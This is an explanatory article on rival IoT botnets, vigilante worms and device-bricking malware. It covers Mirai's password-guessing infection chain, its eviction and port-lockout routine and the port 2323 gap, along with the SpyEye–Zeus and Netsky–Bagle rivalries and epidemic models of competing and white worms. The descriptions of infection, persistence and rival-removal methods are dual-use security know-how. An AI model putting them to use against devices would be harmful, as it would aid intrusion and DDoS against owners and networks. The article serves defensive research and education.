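# Rival botnets, vigilante worms and device-bricking malware competing for hosts

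## Insecure devices, worms and botnets

A lot of malware runs on home routers, security cameras, video recorders and television boxes, the cheap connected devices that make up much of the Internet of Things (IoT). A host is a device or computer that malware runs on. A worm is malware that spreads from host to host by itself, and a botnet is a set of infected hosts under one operator's control. Operators use IoT botnets mostly for distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, in which thousands of hosts send traffic to one website or network until it stops responding. A host pool is all the devices that a given method of attack could take over at a given time. Many operators use the same few methods, so they compete for devices in the same pool. Some malware removes a rival from a host (eviction) and then blocks the way in to keep other malware out (lockout).

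Most of the record of this competition concerns three pieces of malware from 2016 and 2017. One of them, Mirai, began to spread in August 2016 by trying factory passwords on cameras, recorders and routers. Its author published the source code that September, and other people used it to build dozens of separately run variants, which competed for devices with the original and with one another.

Hajime targeted many of the same devices but launched no attacks. According to the security company Radware, Sam Edwards and Ioannis Profetis of Rapidity Networks discovered it in October 2016. Hajime is the best-known vigilante worm, a worm released without permission whose author says it protects devices or the internet.

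BrickerBot appeared in the spring of 2017. It "bricked" insecure devices, damaging their software or storage so that they stopped working until someone repaired or replaced them. Its author defended this as a way to keep the devices out of botnets.

*Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April et al., 2017) traced Mirai's first scan to a single address at a US hosting company in the early hours of August 1, 2016. On September 21 a Mirai botnet hit Krebs on Security, the blog of the journalist Brian Krebs, with 623 gigabits of traffic per second, one of the largest attacks on record at the time. Mirai's source code came out nine days later. On October 21 one of the botnets that followed attacked Dyn, a company that looks up website addresses for its customers, making Amazon, Netflix and Twitter hard to reach. On November 26 a variant with a new way into home routers took some 900,000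 Deutsche Telekom customers offline. Bursztein's *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet* attributes that outage to a bug that knocked the routers out while the variant was trying to infect them. Daniel Kaye, who wrote the variant, told a German court that he had only wanted to control the routers silently.

### Why the devices stay open

Internet traffic carries the address of its destination machine and a port number, between 0 and 65,535, that determines which program on that machine receives it. Web servers usually listen on port 80. Telnet, an old service for logging in to a machine remotely, listens on port 23. A port is open if a program answers on it. An open Telnet port shows a login prompt to anyone who connects, and whoever enters a valid username and password can run commands on the device.

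Attackers can easily learn the password for many cheap devices, because the maker gave every unit of a model the same one and the owner never changed it. Mirai's code contained 62 pairs of usernames and passwords. These were enough to get into hundreds of thousands of devices, according to CISA's *Heightened DDoS Threat Posed by Mirai and Other Botnets*, a US government alert from October 2016.

The other problem is missing updates, which owners often can't fix. *Mirai and Its Heirs* (2026), by Censys, a company that scans the whole internet for reachable services, describes how the flaws get in. A chip maker supplies ready-made software with its chips, the device maker adds its own software and brand, and often nobody takes responsibility for the layer underneath. Boa, a small web server whose developers stopped work on it in 2005, still ran on more than 500,000 hosts in July 2026. Owners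 can't remove Boa, even if they know about it, because the device's software comes as a single signed package that only the maker can replace. The maker won't issue a new package for a model it has abandoned.

Even an available patch may do little good. Known flaws with patches available are by far the biggest risk to connected devices, according to research covered by Geller (2026) in *Hackers seize on vulnerable IoT devices to spy, pivot and route traffic*. Deutsche Telekom is an encouraging exception because it could update its customers' routers automatically, which Antonakakis and colleagues credit for the quick repair after the November attack. Most owners have no such help and no reason to look for it, because an infected router keeps working and, as Censys points out, its owner often can't tell it is infected unless the internet connection suffers.

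### How an infection happens

Mirai is the easiest example to follow because its code is public. An infected host sends short connection requests to random internet addresses on ports 23 and 2323 (a common alternative for Telnet). If a device answers, the host tries ten username and password pairs picked at random from the list of 62. Ten guesses will often miss even when the device's password is on the list, but with many thousands of hosts scanning, another one soon tries the same device.

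When a guess works, the host sends the device's address and password to the operator's server. A separate program, the loader, then logs in to the device, identifies its processor and system, and has it download a matching copy of Mirai. The new copy contacts the operator's command server, listens for attack orders and starts scanning. Because the operator's servers infect the devices that hosts find, Mirai's growth depends on the loader as well as on the number of hosts. Antonakakis and colleagues list a bottleneck at the loader among the possible reasons why Mirai at first spread more slowly than some earlier worms.

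Other malware exploits a flaw in the device's software instead of guessing its password. The variant that hit Deutsche Telekom came in through port 7547, which internet providers use to manage customers' routers remotely. The other steps of infection have changed little in ten years. *FlyLegit botnet hijacks Linux and IoT devices for DDoS* (IntelFusions, 2026) describes a botnet, active since late 2025, that scans for weak Telnet passwords and known flaws, then runs a script on the device to download whichever of seven builds matches its processor. The botnet's operators replace their download servers about once a week.

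### What a reboot does

Mirai deletes its own file after starting and then exists only in the device's working memory, which empties when the power goes off. So restarting the device removes the infection, but it leaves the password unchanged and restores the Telnet service that Mirai had shut down to keep others out. The device is then open to whichever botnet finds it first. CISA therefore told owners to disconnect the device, restart it and change the password before reconnecting it, because a device that went back online with the old password could quickly be reinfected with Mirai.

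Herwig, Harvey and colleagues found in *Measurement and Analysis of Hajime, a Peer-to-peer IoT Botnet* (2019) that the median Hajime infection lasted about five hours, and took this as a sign that devices often restart and are then reinfected. Because a restart removes malware held only in memory, its operator has to keep reinfecting the same hosts. Some operators avoid this by using malware that survives a reboot. FlyLegit, according to IntelFusions, adds itself to the programs that the device runs at start-up.

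### Why operators want a host to themselves

From the traffic they received, Antonakakis and colleagues estimated that most Mirai hosts scanned at under 250 bytes per second. Slammer, a 2003 worm that attacked database servers, scanned at about 6,000 times that rate. The Mirai figure understates what the devices could do, since a host may stop scanning while it attacks or guesses passwords, but these were clearly weak machines with little capacity to share.

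Operators also sell attacks that use their hosts' bandwidth. XLab, part of the Chinese security company Qianxin, reports in *Botnet Rising Star* (2026) that a botnet called Dysphoria offers attacks for tens to hundreds of dollars, depending on duration and bandwidth. If two botnets use the same home connection at the same time, each gets only part of that bandwidth. The security company Trend Micro says in its research on rival IoT botnets that criminal groups fight over routers because the botnet with the most routers is the most powerful.

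*Breaking Down Mirai*, Imperva's analysis of the published code, gives two purposes for the parts that remove other malware: to get the most attack capacity out of each device, and to stop other malware from removing Mirai. It contrasts this with the "multi-tenant" botnets Imperva had met before, so not all botnets sought exclusive possession of their hosts.

Stability and concealment probably matter too, though the evidence is less direct. Two programs competing for a small memory are more likely to slow or crash a device. An owner who notices a bad connection will often restart the router, and if the malware is held only in memory, the restart removes it and both operators lose the host.

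### A limited pool that keeps refilling

The pool of available devices is limited because each method of attack works only on devices with the matching password or flaw, and because operators concentrate on the same few kinds of product. Routers and cameras together accounted for more than 93% of targeted IoT attacks in data from the security company Zscaler (Pogorelec, 2026, *Two device types account for more than 93% of targeted IoT attacks*).

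A botnet can grow very quickly when it exploits a new flaw. In late March 2018, Hajime gained a method for breaking into MikroTik routers, and Herwig and colleagues saw its number of active hosts double almost immediately, to around 95,000. On May 8, Hajime began using a flaw in certain fibre-optic home routers that researchers had made public only ten days earlier.

Attackers keep exploiting old flaws for years. FlyLegit was still exploiting that same fibre-router flaw in 2026. That year, Censys found 117,000 login pages for this general type of home router exposed to the internet, though an exposed login page doesn't prove that the router has the flaw. The attacks Pogorelec describes include attempts to exploit a 13-year-old Linksys flaw.

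Some new devices are already infected when they are sold. Redelinghuys (2026), in *Botnet snares 41K SA TVs*, reports on a botnet of more than 1.3 million television set-top boxes that carried the malware before their buyers plugged them in, so the botnet's operator had them before any rival could compete for them.

Repairs and action by network operators reduce the number of hosts available to botnets. Between September 2016 and February 2017, the number of Mirai hosts on Telefónica Colombia's network fell by 98.5%, which Antonakakis and colleagues interpreted as a sign that some providers had intervened. Seizing a botnet's servers does not fix the devices. In March 2026, US authorities took down the command servers of several botnets, including Kimwolf, which infects Android devices through a debugging service that should never be exposed to the internet. The number of these exposed services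 dropped immediately afterwards, but Censys found that within months it had returned to roughly its level of a year before.

### Honeypots and network telescopes

Researchers cannot get a list of infected hosts from a botnet's operator, so they observe from outside. A honeypot is a decoy device that records attacks. Antonakakis and colleagues ran decoys that imitated the Telnet prompt of a cheap IoT device. They logged everything attackers typed and kept any program the attackers tried to install, but blocked other outgoing traffic so that the decoys could not join in attacks. Between November 2016 and February 2017 they logged 80,000 connection attempts and collected 141 different Mirai programs. Honeypots let researchers collect the malware itself, but only malware that attacks that kind of decoy. Hajime uses different methods to break into devices with different processors, and Herwig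 and colleagues warn that catching all of these methods might take decoys built on many kinds of hardware.

A network telescope is a large block of internet addresses that no device uses. Nobody has a legitimate reason to send anything there, so nearly all the traffic it receives comes from scanning, faults or the side effects of attacks elsewhere. The Mirai study used a telescope of 4.7 million addresses. Mirai picked its targets at random from the whole address space, except for about 340 million addresses on its exclusion list, so about one probe in 840 landed in the telescope.

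The researchers could tell these probes from other traffic by their sequence numbers. Each connection request carries a 32-bit sequence number, which is normally random, but Mirai set it equal to the address it was probing. By chance this should happen once in 2³² packets, or about 86 times among the 370 billion packets that the telescope received over seven months, but the researchers counted 116.2 billion matches.

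Those probes came from 55.4 million addresses, although Mirai never had more than about 600,000 hosts at once. Internet providers keep giving their customers new addresses, so one camera can appear under dozens of them. To avoid counting the same device repeatedly, the researchers counted only the hosts that were scanning at the start of each hour. A network telescope also misses any host that isn't scanning. Mirai's scanning quirk doesn't by itself identify the operator, since variants that kept the original scanner produce it too.

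*TSUBAME Report Overflow (Oct-Dec 2025)* (2026), from JPCERT/CC, the team that coordinates responses to computer attacks in Japan, traces much of the country's outgoing Telnet traffic in late 2025 to particular groups of video recorders.

### How large the exposed pool is now

There is no single figure for the number of vulnerable devices, since each method of attack works on a different set. The Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that scans the internet for unsafe services, found almost 800,000 addresses with exposed Telnet servers in January 2026, according to TechRadar's *Experts flag around 800,000 Telnet servers exposed to remote attacks*. Some of these will have good passwords, but the scan also misses devices whose Telnet port a botnet has already closed, so the number that password guessing could reach may be higher or lower.

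Counts of infected devices are further evidence that Mirai's original method, exploiting weak passwords, still yields hundreds of thousands of hosts. Shadowserver's *CRITICAL* (2026), a special report from August, covers about 296,000 devices in the Dysphoria botnet. In July, XLab counted up to 239,000 of the botnet's hosts online in a day outside mainland China. XLab names weak passwords for Telnet and SSH, Telnet's encrypted successor, as the botnet's main way of spreading.

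Methods that don't depend on open ports reach much further. Kimwolf spreads through residential proxy networks, which route strangers' traffic through home connections, so it reaches devices behind the router that internet-wide scans miss. After the March takedown, it split into more than 20 competing botnets. Over the same period, the number of devices taking part in DDoS attacks each day rose from roughly 1 million to between 8 and 9 million, according to figures from Nokia's Deepfield team cited by Censys.

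## How malware removes rivals and locks them out

Most of what analysts know about how malware competes for hosts comes from reading its code. Sometimes the author publishes the code, as with Mirai. Otherwise, analysts reverse-engineer a program found on a honeypot or an infected machine. By 2004, before the IoT, Windows worms already contained routines to remove one another.

### Rivalry on personal computers

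In early 2004, three families of worms, Mydoom, Bagle and Netsky, spread when people opened email attachments. Netsky's author aimed it at the other two. The second version, Netsky.B, deleted the files and registry entries of two versions of Mydoom and one version of another worm, Mimail, according to eWeek's *MyDoom.F-mm Starting Slow, But Has Scary Potential*. The registry stores Windows settings, including a list of programs to run at start-up, so a worm that loses its entry there usually doesn't come back after a restart.

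The Finnish security company F-Secure (2004) logged the dispute between Bagle and Netsky almost day by day in March. Bagle.J, from the first days of the month, contained a hidden message to Netsky: "don't ruine our bussiness, wanna start a war ?" Netsky.G, which appeared on March 4, tried to uninstall Bagle, as earlier versions had. It also carried a message insulting the Bagle and Mydoom writers and proposing to meet in person somewhere in the United States. Later that month, the newest Bagle versions began to end Netsky's running programs and delete its start-up entries.

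The word "business" in Bagle.J's message may have been literal. Bagle installed Mitglieder, a program that spammers used to relay their mail through other people's computers. Somebody had also installed Mitglieder through the back door that Mydoom left open, and F-Secure suspected that one group was behind both worms. If so, that group lost a spam relay each time Netsky cleaned a computer.

By 2010, criminals could buy malware that removed its rivals. Zeus was the leading kit for stealing bank logins, and its basic version had cost about $4,000 before the price doubled. SpyEye, a competing kit, went on sale in January 2010 for $500. Version 1.0.7 added a feature that removed Zeus, according to SonicWall's *SpyEye crimeware toolkit* (2010), and Krebs on Security (2010) described this as a key selling point.

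IOActive's *Reversal and Analysis of Zeus and SpyEye Banking Trojans* (2012) explains how SpyEye removed Zeus. A one-byte setting in SpyEye's configuration file turned this feature on or off. When it was on, SpyEye triggered Zeus's built-in shutdown command through a channel that Zeus kept open for messages from other programs on the same computer, then deleted Zeus's program file. The same start-up routine then disabled Windows Defender, Microsoft's security software.

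SpyEye could also exploit a rival without evicting it. eWeek's *SpyEye Bot Kit Takes on Zeus* describes a function that tried to intercept the requests Zeus sent to its operator's servers. To keep Zeus from doing the same, SpyEye loaded a fresh copy of the Windows code it needed for some of its traffic, bypassing any changes Zeus had made to the copy already in use.

Zeus's creator stopped work on it that autumn and handed the source code to SpyEye's developer, according to hacker forums cited in Krebs on Security's *SpyEye v. ZeuS Rivalry Ends in Quiet Merger* (2010). An expert quoted by eWeek had thought the makers of Zeus might retaliate.

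### Mirai's routine

When Mirai starts on a device, it runs three modules beside its main program. One launches attacks and another scans for new hosts. The third, the "killer", deals with rivals. Sinanovic and Mrdovic (2017) describe its work in this order:

1. It ends the programs that are listening on ports 22, 23 and 80. These are normally SSH, Telnet and the web page for changing the device's settings.
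2. It occupies those ports itself. Normally only one program can listen on a port at a time, so the old services can't start again while Mirai is running.
3. It searches the device's memory for similar malware from other attackers and ends whatever it finds. It repeats this search for as long as it runs.

The first two steps lock rivals out, and the third removes them. Mirai needs both because a rival's other hosts could find and reinfect the device if Telnet stayed open, and closing the ports alone would not remove any malware already on the device.

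The rivals Mirai was meant to remove included two other families of IoT malware, .anime and Qbot, and other Mirai variants, according to Antonakakis and colleagues. They found aggressive removal of competitors in a sample from September 29, 2016, the day before the source code was released. By then Mirai had already attacked Krebs on Security and held between 200,000 and 300,000 hosts. It may have grown that large without removing many rivals, though the researchers had only 24 samples from the weeks before the release and could have missed an earlier version of the routine. Variants built from the published code started with a program designed to remove similar malware.

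A Mirai botnet also has to avoid competing with itself, since many of its hosts may find the same device. Each copy occupies port 48101 so that only one runs on a device, according to *New Variants of Mirai and Analysis* (Ling, Xu and colleagues, 2020).

Not every Mirai botnet necessarily used the whole routine. NSFOCUS's *Mirai Source Code Analysis Report* reproduces the part that closes Telnet, and whoever builds the program decides whether to include that part. To find out what a particular botnet did, an analyst therefore needs a sample of the program it installed.

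### The gap at port 2323

Mirai broke into devices through two Telnet ports, 23 and 2323, but its list of ports to close against rivals included only the first of these. According to Griffioen (2022), in *Cyber Threat Intelligence*, some network operators move Telnet to 2323 because port 23 attracts so much unwanted traffic. Mirai's author knew this and sent a tenth of the scanning traffic to 2323. On a device where Telnet had been moved, Mirai entered through port 2323 and left it open, while blocking port 23, which had no Telnet service.

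Any rival that had the password could then log in too. Griffioen observed one host running two variants, XWIFZ and AKUMA. AKUMA arrived ten days after XWIFZ, and both ran until the device restarted. Of the infected devices in the study, 8.9% had more than one variant at the same time.

Mirai's memory search was supposed to catch such cases. It most likely failed because it could recognise only the malware its author had programmed it to find, and new variants kept appearing under new names. Because eviction was unreliable, a mistake in the lockout mattered more.

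Most variants inherited the mistake, but some authors found and fixed it. Griffioen found no rivals on devices running the variants MASUTA or SORA, whereas thousands of devices with MIORI or JOSHO had a second infection. Other operators stopped scanning port 2323, probably to save effort, because more than 20 times as many devices answer on port 23. This also meant that their botnets took over fewer devices that they couldn't close to rivals.

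Antonakakis and colleagues instead list the closing of both ports 23 and 2323 among the features that Mirai gained before its release. Some early samples may have done this, but their own summary of Mirai's defenses mentions only ports 22 and 23. Griffioen lists ports 22, 23 and 80, as do Sinanovic and Mrdovic. The double infections also fit better with a list that omits 2323.

### Surviving a reboot and other ways to keep a host

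Eviction and lockout work only while the malware is running. Restarting the device removes both Mirai and Hajime, along with the blocks they put in place, including Hajime's blocks on four ports.

Hajime's operator has to break into a device again after it restarts, but Mozi, another large IoT botnet, survives a restart. Böck, Sundermann and colleagues (2023) explain in *The End of the Canonical IoT Botnet* that Mozi copies itself into the folders that hold a device's start-up programs. After a restart it runs again, gives itself a new identity and rejoins the botnet as if it had just infected the device.

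Mozi keeps a copy of itself in the device's storage. This gives it a large advantage just after a restart, because it can run from that copy while other botnets have to find the device again. A rival could still get in through a flaw that Mozi doesn't block and delete Mozi's files. The stored copy also leaves evidence for an owner or investigator to find, which Mirai avoids by deleting its own file.

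Another approach is to stop the device from restarting. AhnLab's *New Mirai Variant Targets IoT Devices* (2020) examines a variant called KiraV2 that has one routine to prevent reboots and a separate one to end other programs. A routine that blocks reboots cannot keep a device running if someone unplugs it.

An operator can also look for hosts that rival botnets can't infect. Böck and colleagues counted 10 weaknesses that Hajime exploits and 15 that Mozi exploits, and found only four in common, including weak Telnet passwords. The rest had been public for years, so either operator could have copied the other's methods. The researchers speculate that the operators avoided overlap to have devices to themselves. That is plausible, but the operators may simply have added the methods that were easiest for them, and the lists of exploits don't show which explanation is right.

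### Miners and recent botnets

Operators of cryptocurrency-mining malware have an even more direct reason to evict rivals. Mining is repeated calculation, so their income depends on how much processor time the malware gets. If two miners share a machine equally, each earns about half what it would alone. Kinsing, which has infected Linux servers since about 2020, runs a script that ends other miners and deletes their files before starting its own miner.

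Some mining malware ends any program that uses more than a certain share of the processor, without trying to identify it, on the assumption that it is probably another miner. This can catch miners that aren't on any list of known rivals, but on a busy server it may also shut down the server's main program, which is likely to make the owner investigate.

RondoDox is a botnet that researchers first described in 2025. According to the security company CloudSEK, one of its components checks the running programs about every 45 seconds and ends any that aren't on a list of permitted ones. This works even against rivals that its developers have never heard of, which Mirai missed because it searched for known rivals. But the list may leave out a program the device needs, a serious problem for malware that has to run on hundreds of different models.

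### What the code can show

Code is good evidence of what malware can do and which rivals its author had in mind. A program that names .anime and Qbot and includes an instruction to end them leaves little doubt that its author meant to remove them. Code can also reveal mistakes the author didn't notice, such as the one at port 2323.

The published Mirai source code closes port 80, but a particular Mirai botnet may not, because the family has many variants. *Tracking Mirai variants* (Liu and Wang, 2018) linked more than 32,000 samples, collected by May 2018, to dozens of variants and over 1,000 command servers. Analysts usually sorted samples by the name that each variant's author had put in the code, such as MASUTA or SORA. Liu and Wang considered this too coarse because it hid differences between variants, so they compared settings, attack methods and password lists instead.

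The malware's code doesn't show how often eviction succeeds, because that depends on which rivals are on the device, whether the malware recognises them and whether they remove it first. When SpyEye's Zeus remover came out, its author was already advertising it, but eWeek noted that nobody had yet proven it effective. To measure success, researchers have to track which malware is running on the same hosts over time.

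Motives are even less certain. Imperva explained Mirai's eviction routine as a way to gain attack capacity and avoid removal. Both are sensible inferences from what the routine does, but the author of a later variant may have kept it only because it came with the code. Messages inside malware are more direct evidence of motive, though they may be boasts or attempts to mislead. One Netsky version contained a promise that it would be the last. More versions soon followed, and F-Secure could only guess whether the author had broken the promise or somebody else had taken over the source code.

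### Why a lockout is not a repair

Mirai makes a device safer from other botnets that guess Telnet passwords by closing its Telnet port, but it doesn't fix the weakness. A repair would change the password, correct the faulty software or permanently turn off the unneeded service. Mirai only blocks the port while it is running, and its operator can use the device during that time.

The operator also keeps the passwords that Mirai's hosts have reported. Griffioen points out that these make it easy to infect the same device again after a restart.

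The lockout doesn't cover every way in, even while it lasts. Antonakakis and colleagues note that Mirai leaves some services open, including encrypted web pages and FTP, an old file-transfer service. A rival that knows of a flaw in one of them can still get in. The original Mirai also doesn't close port 7547, which the Deutsche Telekom variant used.

A lockout can also make repair harder. Ling and colleagues observe that closing Telnet, SSH and the web service keeps out administrators as well as other malware. The owner may be unable to open the settings page to change the password. Network operators that scan for open Telnet ports will also miss the device, although it will be vulnerable again after the next power cut. Restarting the device restores the settings page but also reopens Telnet, which is why CISA told owners to disconnect the device first.

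## Mathematical models of competing worms

A host that loses its malware in a restart can be infected again. Epidemiologists model the same cycle in diseases that leave no immunity, such as gonorrhea. Computer scientists have adapted these models to work out which of two competing worms survives, and whether a protective worm could eliminate a harmful one.

### The reproduction number

The reproduction number (R0) of a botnet is the average number of new infections that one infected host causes when all other hosts are open to infection. If R0 is below 1, the botnet dies out unless its operator keeps adding hosts.

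For a worm that probes random addresses, R0 depends on the number of vulnerable devices. Suppose, for illustration, that an infected host probes 40,000 addresses before a restart removes the worm. If vulnerable devices occupy 400,000 of the internet's roughly 4 billion addresses, about four of those probes reach one of them. If half of the attacks succeed, R0 is 2, and halving the number of vulnerable devices would reduce it to 1.

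As a botnet grows, more of its probes land on hosts that are already infected. The number of new infections each infected host causes therefore falls to R0 multiplied by the share of hosts still open to infection. *Some simple rules for estimating reproduction numbers* (2018) calls this product the invasion reproduction number. A botnet grows while this number is above 1 and shrinks while it is below 1.

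### Why the stronger botnet excludes the weaker

Take a pool in which every host is open, held by botnet A or held by botnet B. Let S, A and B stand for the three shares, which add up to 1. Each botnet infects open hosts at a rate β. Its hosts lose the infection at a rate δ and become open again. A's share then changes at the rate

A × (βS − δ)

and B's share follows the same formula with its own β and δ. For each botnet, R0 is β/δ.

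If worm A has an R0 of 2, it grows on its own until only half the hosts are open. Each infected host then causes 2 × ½ = 1 new infection, just enough to replace itself. If worm B then arrives with an R0 of 1.5, it can grow only if more than two thirds of the hosts are open, since 1.5 × ⅔ = 1. With half of them open, each host infected by B causes only 0.75 new infections, so B dies out.

B would die out even if it arrived first. It would leave two thirds of the hosts open, and each A host would cause about 1.33 new infections. A would then grow until only half the hosts were open, too few for B. Ecologists call this competitive exclusion, in which two species live on the same limited resource and the one with even a slight advantage eventually displaces the other. A doesn't need an eviction routine, because B loses hosts as they restart and A takes so many of the open hosts that B can't replace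 them.

The result holds even when some hosts can't reach others directly. Prakash, Beutel and colleagues proved it in *Winner Takes All* (2012) for any connected network, provided that all hosts respond to the two viruses in the same way and none carries both. They also simulated the contest on a map of internet routing and on a model of contacts among 1.6 million people in Portland, Oregon. In both simulations the weaker virus died out, although it could have survived alone.

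Exclusion can take a long time, however. *Extinction time for the weaker of two competing SIS epidemics* (Lopes and Luczak, 2018) derives how long the weaker strain lasts under random mixing. With R0 values of 2 and 1.5, it lasts roughly 4 × ln N times the average length of an infection, where N is the number of hosts. For 100,000 hosts and infections that last a day, that is about a month and a half. If the weaker strain's R0 were 1.9 instead, it would last more than seven months. Mirai variants share most of their code and may well be this closely matched, so a new exploit or a police takedown could easily change the outcome before one variant eliminated the other.

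### When one botnet can seize the other's hosts

So far, B has had to wait for A's hosts to restart, but some malware can take over an occupied host directly. *Spatial Super-Infection and Co-Infection Dynamics in Networks* (2025) distinguishes super-infection, in which one pathogen "steals" a host from another, from co-infection, in which a host carries both. *Adaptive Mitigation of Multi-Virus Propagation* (Lee, Clark and colleagues, 2016) makes the same distinction between competing and co-existing malware. The devices on which Griffioen found two Mirai variants running at once were co-infected. A takeover is a super-infection, which requires B to have both a way in and a working eviction routine.

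Ventura, Moreno and Rodrigues (2020), in *The role of time scale in the spreading of asymmetrically interacting diseases*, analyzed a model in which B can seize A's hosts but A can't seize B's. Let α be the effectiveness of B's attack on one of A's hosts, compared with its attack on an open host. If A's lockout is perfect, α is 0. If the lockout makes no difference, α is 1. B's share now changes at the rate

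B × (β(S + αA) − δ)

and A loses whatever hosts B seizes. Suppose A is established with its R0 of 2, so that half the hosts are open and A holds the other half. B can invade if 1.5 × (½ + ½α) is greater than 1, which is true once α exceeds one third. B therefore doesn't need to be very good at takeovers to survive against a stronger rival.

A can survive alongside B only if B seizes A's hosts slowly enough. This example assumes that both botnets lose hosts at the same rate, and it measures time in average infection lengths. If B is established alone, it holds a third of the hosts and leaves two thirds open. If A then infected a few hosts, it would grow at a rate of 2 × ⅔ − 1 = ⅓ without takeovers, but B would seize its hosts at a rate of 1.5 × ⅓ × α, or α/2. A can therefore spread only if α is below ⅔. Both botnets persist if α is between ⅓ and ⅔, and A dies out above ⅔ despite its higher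 R0.

Speed also matters. If B both infects and loses hosts twice as fast, its R0 is unchanged and it still needs an α of more than one third to invade. But it takes over A's hosts twice as fast, so A dies out whenever α exceeds one third.

The value of α depends on the pair of botnets. It would be near 0 when a worm that only guesses Telnet passwords attacks devices held by a Mirai variant that has closed every Telnet port. It could be close to 1 when the original Mirai holds devices with a flaw that a rival can exploit through port 7547, which Mirai leaves open.

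### Niches and help from outside

B can also survive without takeovers if it has a large enough niche of hosts that A can't reach. Suppose this niche is a share n of B's potential hosts. A leaves half of the shared hosts open, so n + (1 − n)/2 of B's potential hosts are open. B needs more than two thirds to be open, so it survives if n exceeds one third. A persists too, because B alone would leave two thirds of the shared hosts open and A needs only half.

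Hajime and Mozi share few exploits, which suggests that each has its own niche. Böck and colleagues measured both botnets and concluded that no single botnet now represents IoT botnets in general, as Mirai and its variants once did. But counting exploits doesn't show how many devices each exploit can compromise, so n can't be estimated from the count.

Two worms may also reach the same hosts by different routes, for example one by scanning addresses and the other through residential proxies. *Competing Epidemics on Graphs* (Doshi, Mallick and Eun, 2021) modeled this as two networks over the same hosts and found conditions under which both viruses persist. *May the Best Meme Win!* (2013) found that it is harder to suppress a rival completely when the connections in the two networks are negatively correlated.

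A head start may matter in such cases. Doshi and colleagues concluded that the starting point never affects which viruses survive. Later that year, *Competitive epidemic networks with multiple survival-of-the-fittest outcomes* (Ye, 2021) identified conditions under which either virus can win, depending on how many hosts each has at the start. This contradicts Doshi and colleagues' general claim, but not the simpler result for two viruses on one shared network.

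An operator can also keep a losing botnet alive by reseeding, which means infecting hosts from its own servers. Operators who have saved the passwords of their former hosts can do this more easily. In the first example, each B host causes 0.75 new infections on average. Those cause 0.75 as many again, and so on, so one reseeded host leads on average to four infections, counting itself. If infections last a day and the operator adds 1,000 hosts a day, B levels off at about 4,000 hosts. Reseeding corresponds to infection from an outside reservoir, such as an animal population, in disease models. According to *Some simple rules for estimating reproduction numbers*, R0 no longer determines whether a strain goes extinct when there is such a reservoir.

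### Bricking and a pool that refills

These models assume a fixed number of devices, but bricking reduces that number and sales of insecure devices increase it. If b vulnerable devices join the pool each day and owners retire a fraction d of the pool each day, its size settles at b/d, where arrivals equal departures. If someone also bricks a fraction k of the pool each day, its size settles at b/(d + k).

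These numbers are illustrative, not estimates. With b = 5,000 and d = 0.001, the pool holds 5 million devices, and each stays in it for 1,000 days on average. Bricking 1% of the pool a day (k = 0.01) cuts the pool to about 455,000 devices, with most of the fall in the first few months.

For a worm that scans at random, R0 is proportional to the size of the pool of vulnerable devices, so a botnet's R0 of 2 drops below 1 once the pool has halved. In this example that takes about ten weeks, or less if bricking also shortens infections. Bricking malware could therefore stop a botnet from sustaining itself long before destroying most of the devices.

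But keeping the pool small requires bricking devices indefinitely. In the first year, this campaign would brick about 5.7 million devices, more than the pool held at the start. After that, it would have to keep bricking about 4,500 of the 5,000 new devices that arrive each day. If it stopped, the pool would regrow to about 1.8 million devices in a year, half its original size in 20 months and 90% of its original size in six years. Any botnet with an original R0 of 2 could spread again after those 20 months.

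The example also assumes that owners don't replace bricked devices with equally insecure ones. If half of them did, the pool would level off at about 833,000 instead of 455,000. Another assumption is that bricking reaches every device equally. A botnet's lockout might protect its own hosts, in which case bricking would mainly destroy devices that nobody was using for attacks.

### A protective worm that asks first

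A protective worm can shrink the pool of vulnerable devices without destroying any. In *Ethics in rotten apples*, Bonacina, Echegoyen and colleagues (2023) modeled one that gives the owner a chance to act first. They called it a white worm and its malicious rival a black worm.

In one model, the white worm enters a vulnerable device, lies dormant and prompts the owner to install an update. Owners respond at rate γ. If the owner hasn't acted, the white worm activates at rate ε, uses the device to spread, and then forces the update at rate μ. Either kind of update removes both worms and protects the device permanently. The black worm starts spreading as soon as it enters a device and stays until an update removes it.

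A device can carry both worms, so it has seven possible states. It can be vulnerable, infected by the black worm alone, or protected. It can also carry a dormant or an active white worm, in each case with or without the black worm.

Bonacina and colleagues gave both worms an infection rate of 1.1, on the assumption that they exploit the same flaw. They set μ to 1 and varied ε from 0.01 to 1,000 and γ from 0.1 to 100. They then simulated the contest on three kinds of network:

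- In a complete network of 100 devices, where every device connects to every other, the botnet all but disappeared across a wide range of settings. The ratio ε/γ mainly determined whether owners or the worm did the patching.
- In a random network, where every pair of devices has the same chance of a connection, the white worm dismantled the botnet only if ε/γ was high enough. If owners updated much faster than the worm activated, it vanished before it could spread.
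- In a power-law network, where the number of connections varies between devices, the black worm never captured everything. But more than 20% of devices were still in the botnet after the white worm had gone, even when it activated very quickly.

A botnet can survive in this model because the white worm deletes itself after patching a device. Once all of an infected device's neighbors have been patched, none of them carries the white worm, so it cannot reach that device.

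The botnet can also be much larger during a run than at the end. When owners were very slow to update, the black worm held nearly every device at some point, even in runs where the white worm later removed it. An operator needs only a short time with that many hosts to launch a large attack. Bonacina and colleagues concluded that either the owner or the worm has to act very quickly, so a white worm can't wait long for the owner to act. Whether it is ethical for the worm to act without consent is a separate question.

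Two modelling choices make these figures less reliable. The simulations applied the infection rate to each connection, so a device in the complete network, with 99 connections, spread its worm about 99 times as fast as a device with one connection. This helps explain why the white worm did so well there. The power-law network used an exponent of 10, which makes a device with twice as many connections about a thousand times rarer. Networks dominated by a few hubs usually have exponents between 2 and 3, so the 20% figure may not apply to them.

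Four of the same researchers corrected for the number of connections in a later version, Teixeira, Echegoyen and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of defensive and malicious worm co-propagation across networked systems*. They used networks of 10,000 devices with an average of ten connections each, and divided the infection rates by that average. They also gave the white worm's R0 a formula, where β is its infection rate:

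R0 = (β/μ) × ε/(ε + γ)

The second factor is the share of dormant worms that activate before the owner updates the device. Waiting for the owner greatly reduces a polite worm's reach. With β/μ = 2 and no waiting, R0 is 2 and the worm eventually protects about 80% of devices under random mixing. If it activates four times as fast as owners update, it protects about 64%. If the two rates are equal, R0 is 1 and the worm never spreads widely. With the 2023 β/μ value of 1.1, even a worm that never waited would protect no more than about 18%.

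Preventing a botnet from forming at all is harder still. Even a white worm that activates immediately needs an infection rate that exceeds the black worm's by more than μ. The worms in the 2023 model can't meet that condition because they spread equally fast. Teixeira and colleagues concluded that an effective white worm has to be intrusive, and suggested that coordinated automatic patching might protect as many devices without a white worm.

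### An earlier model of fighting worms

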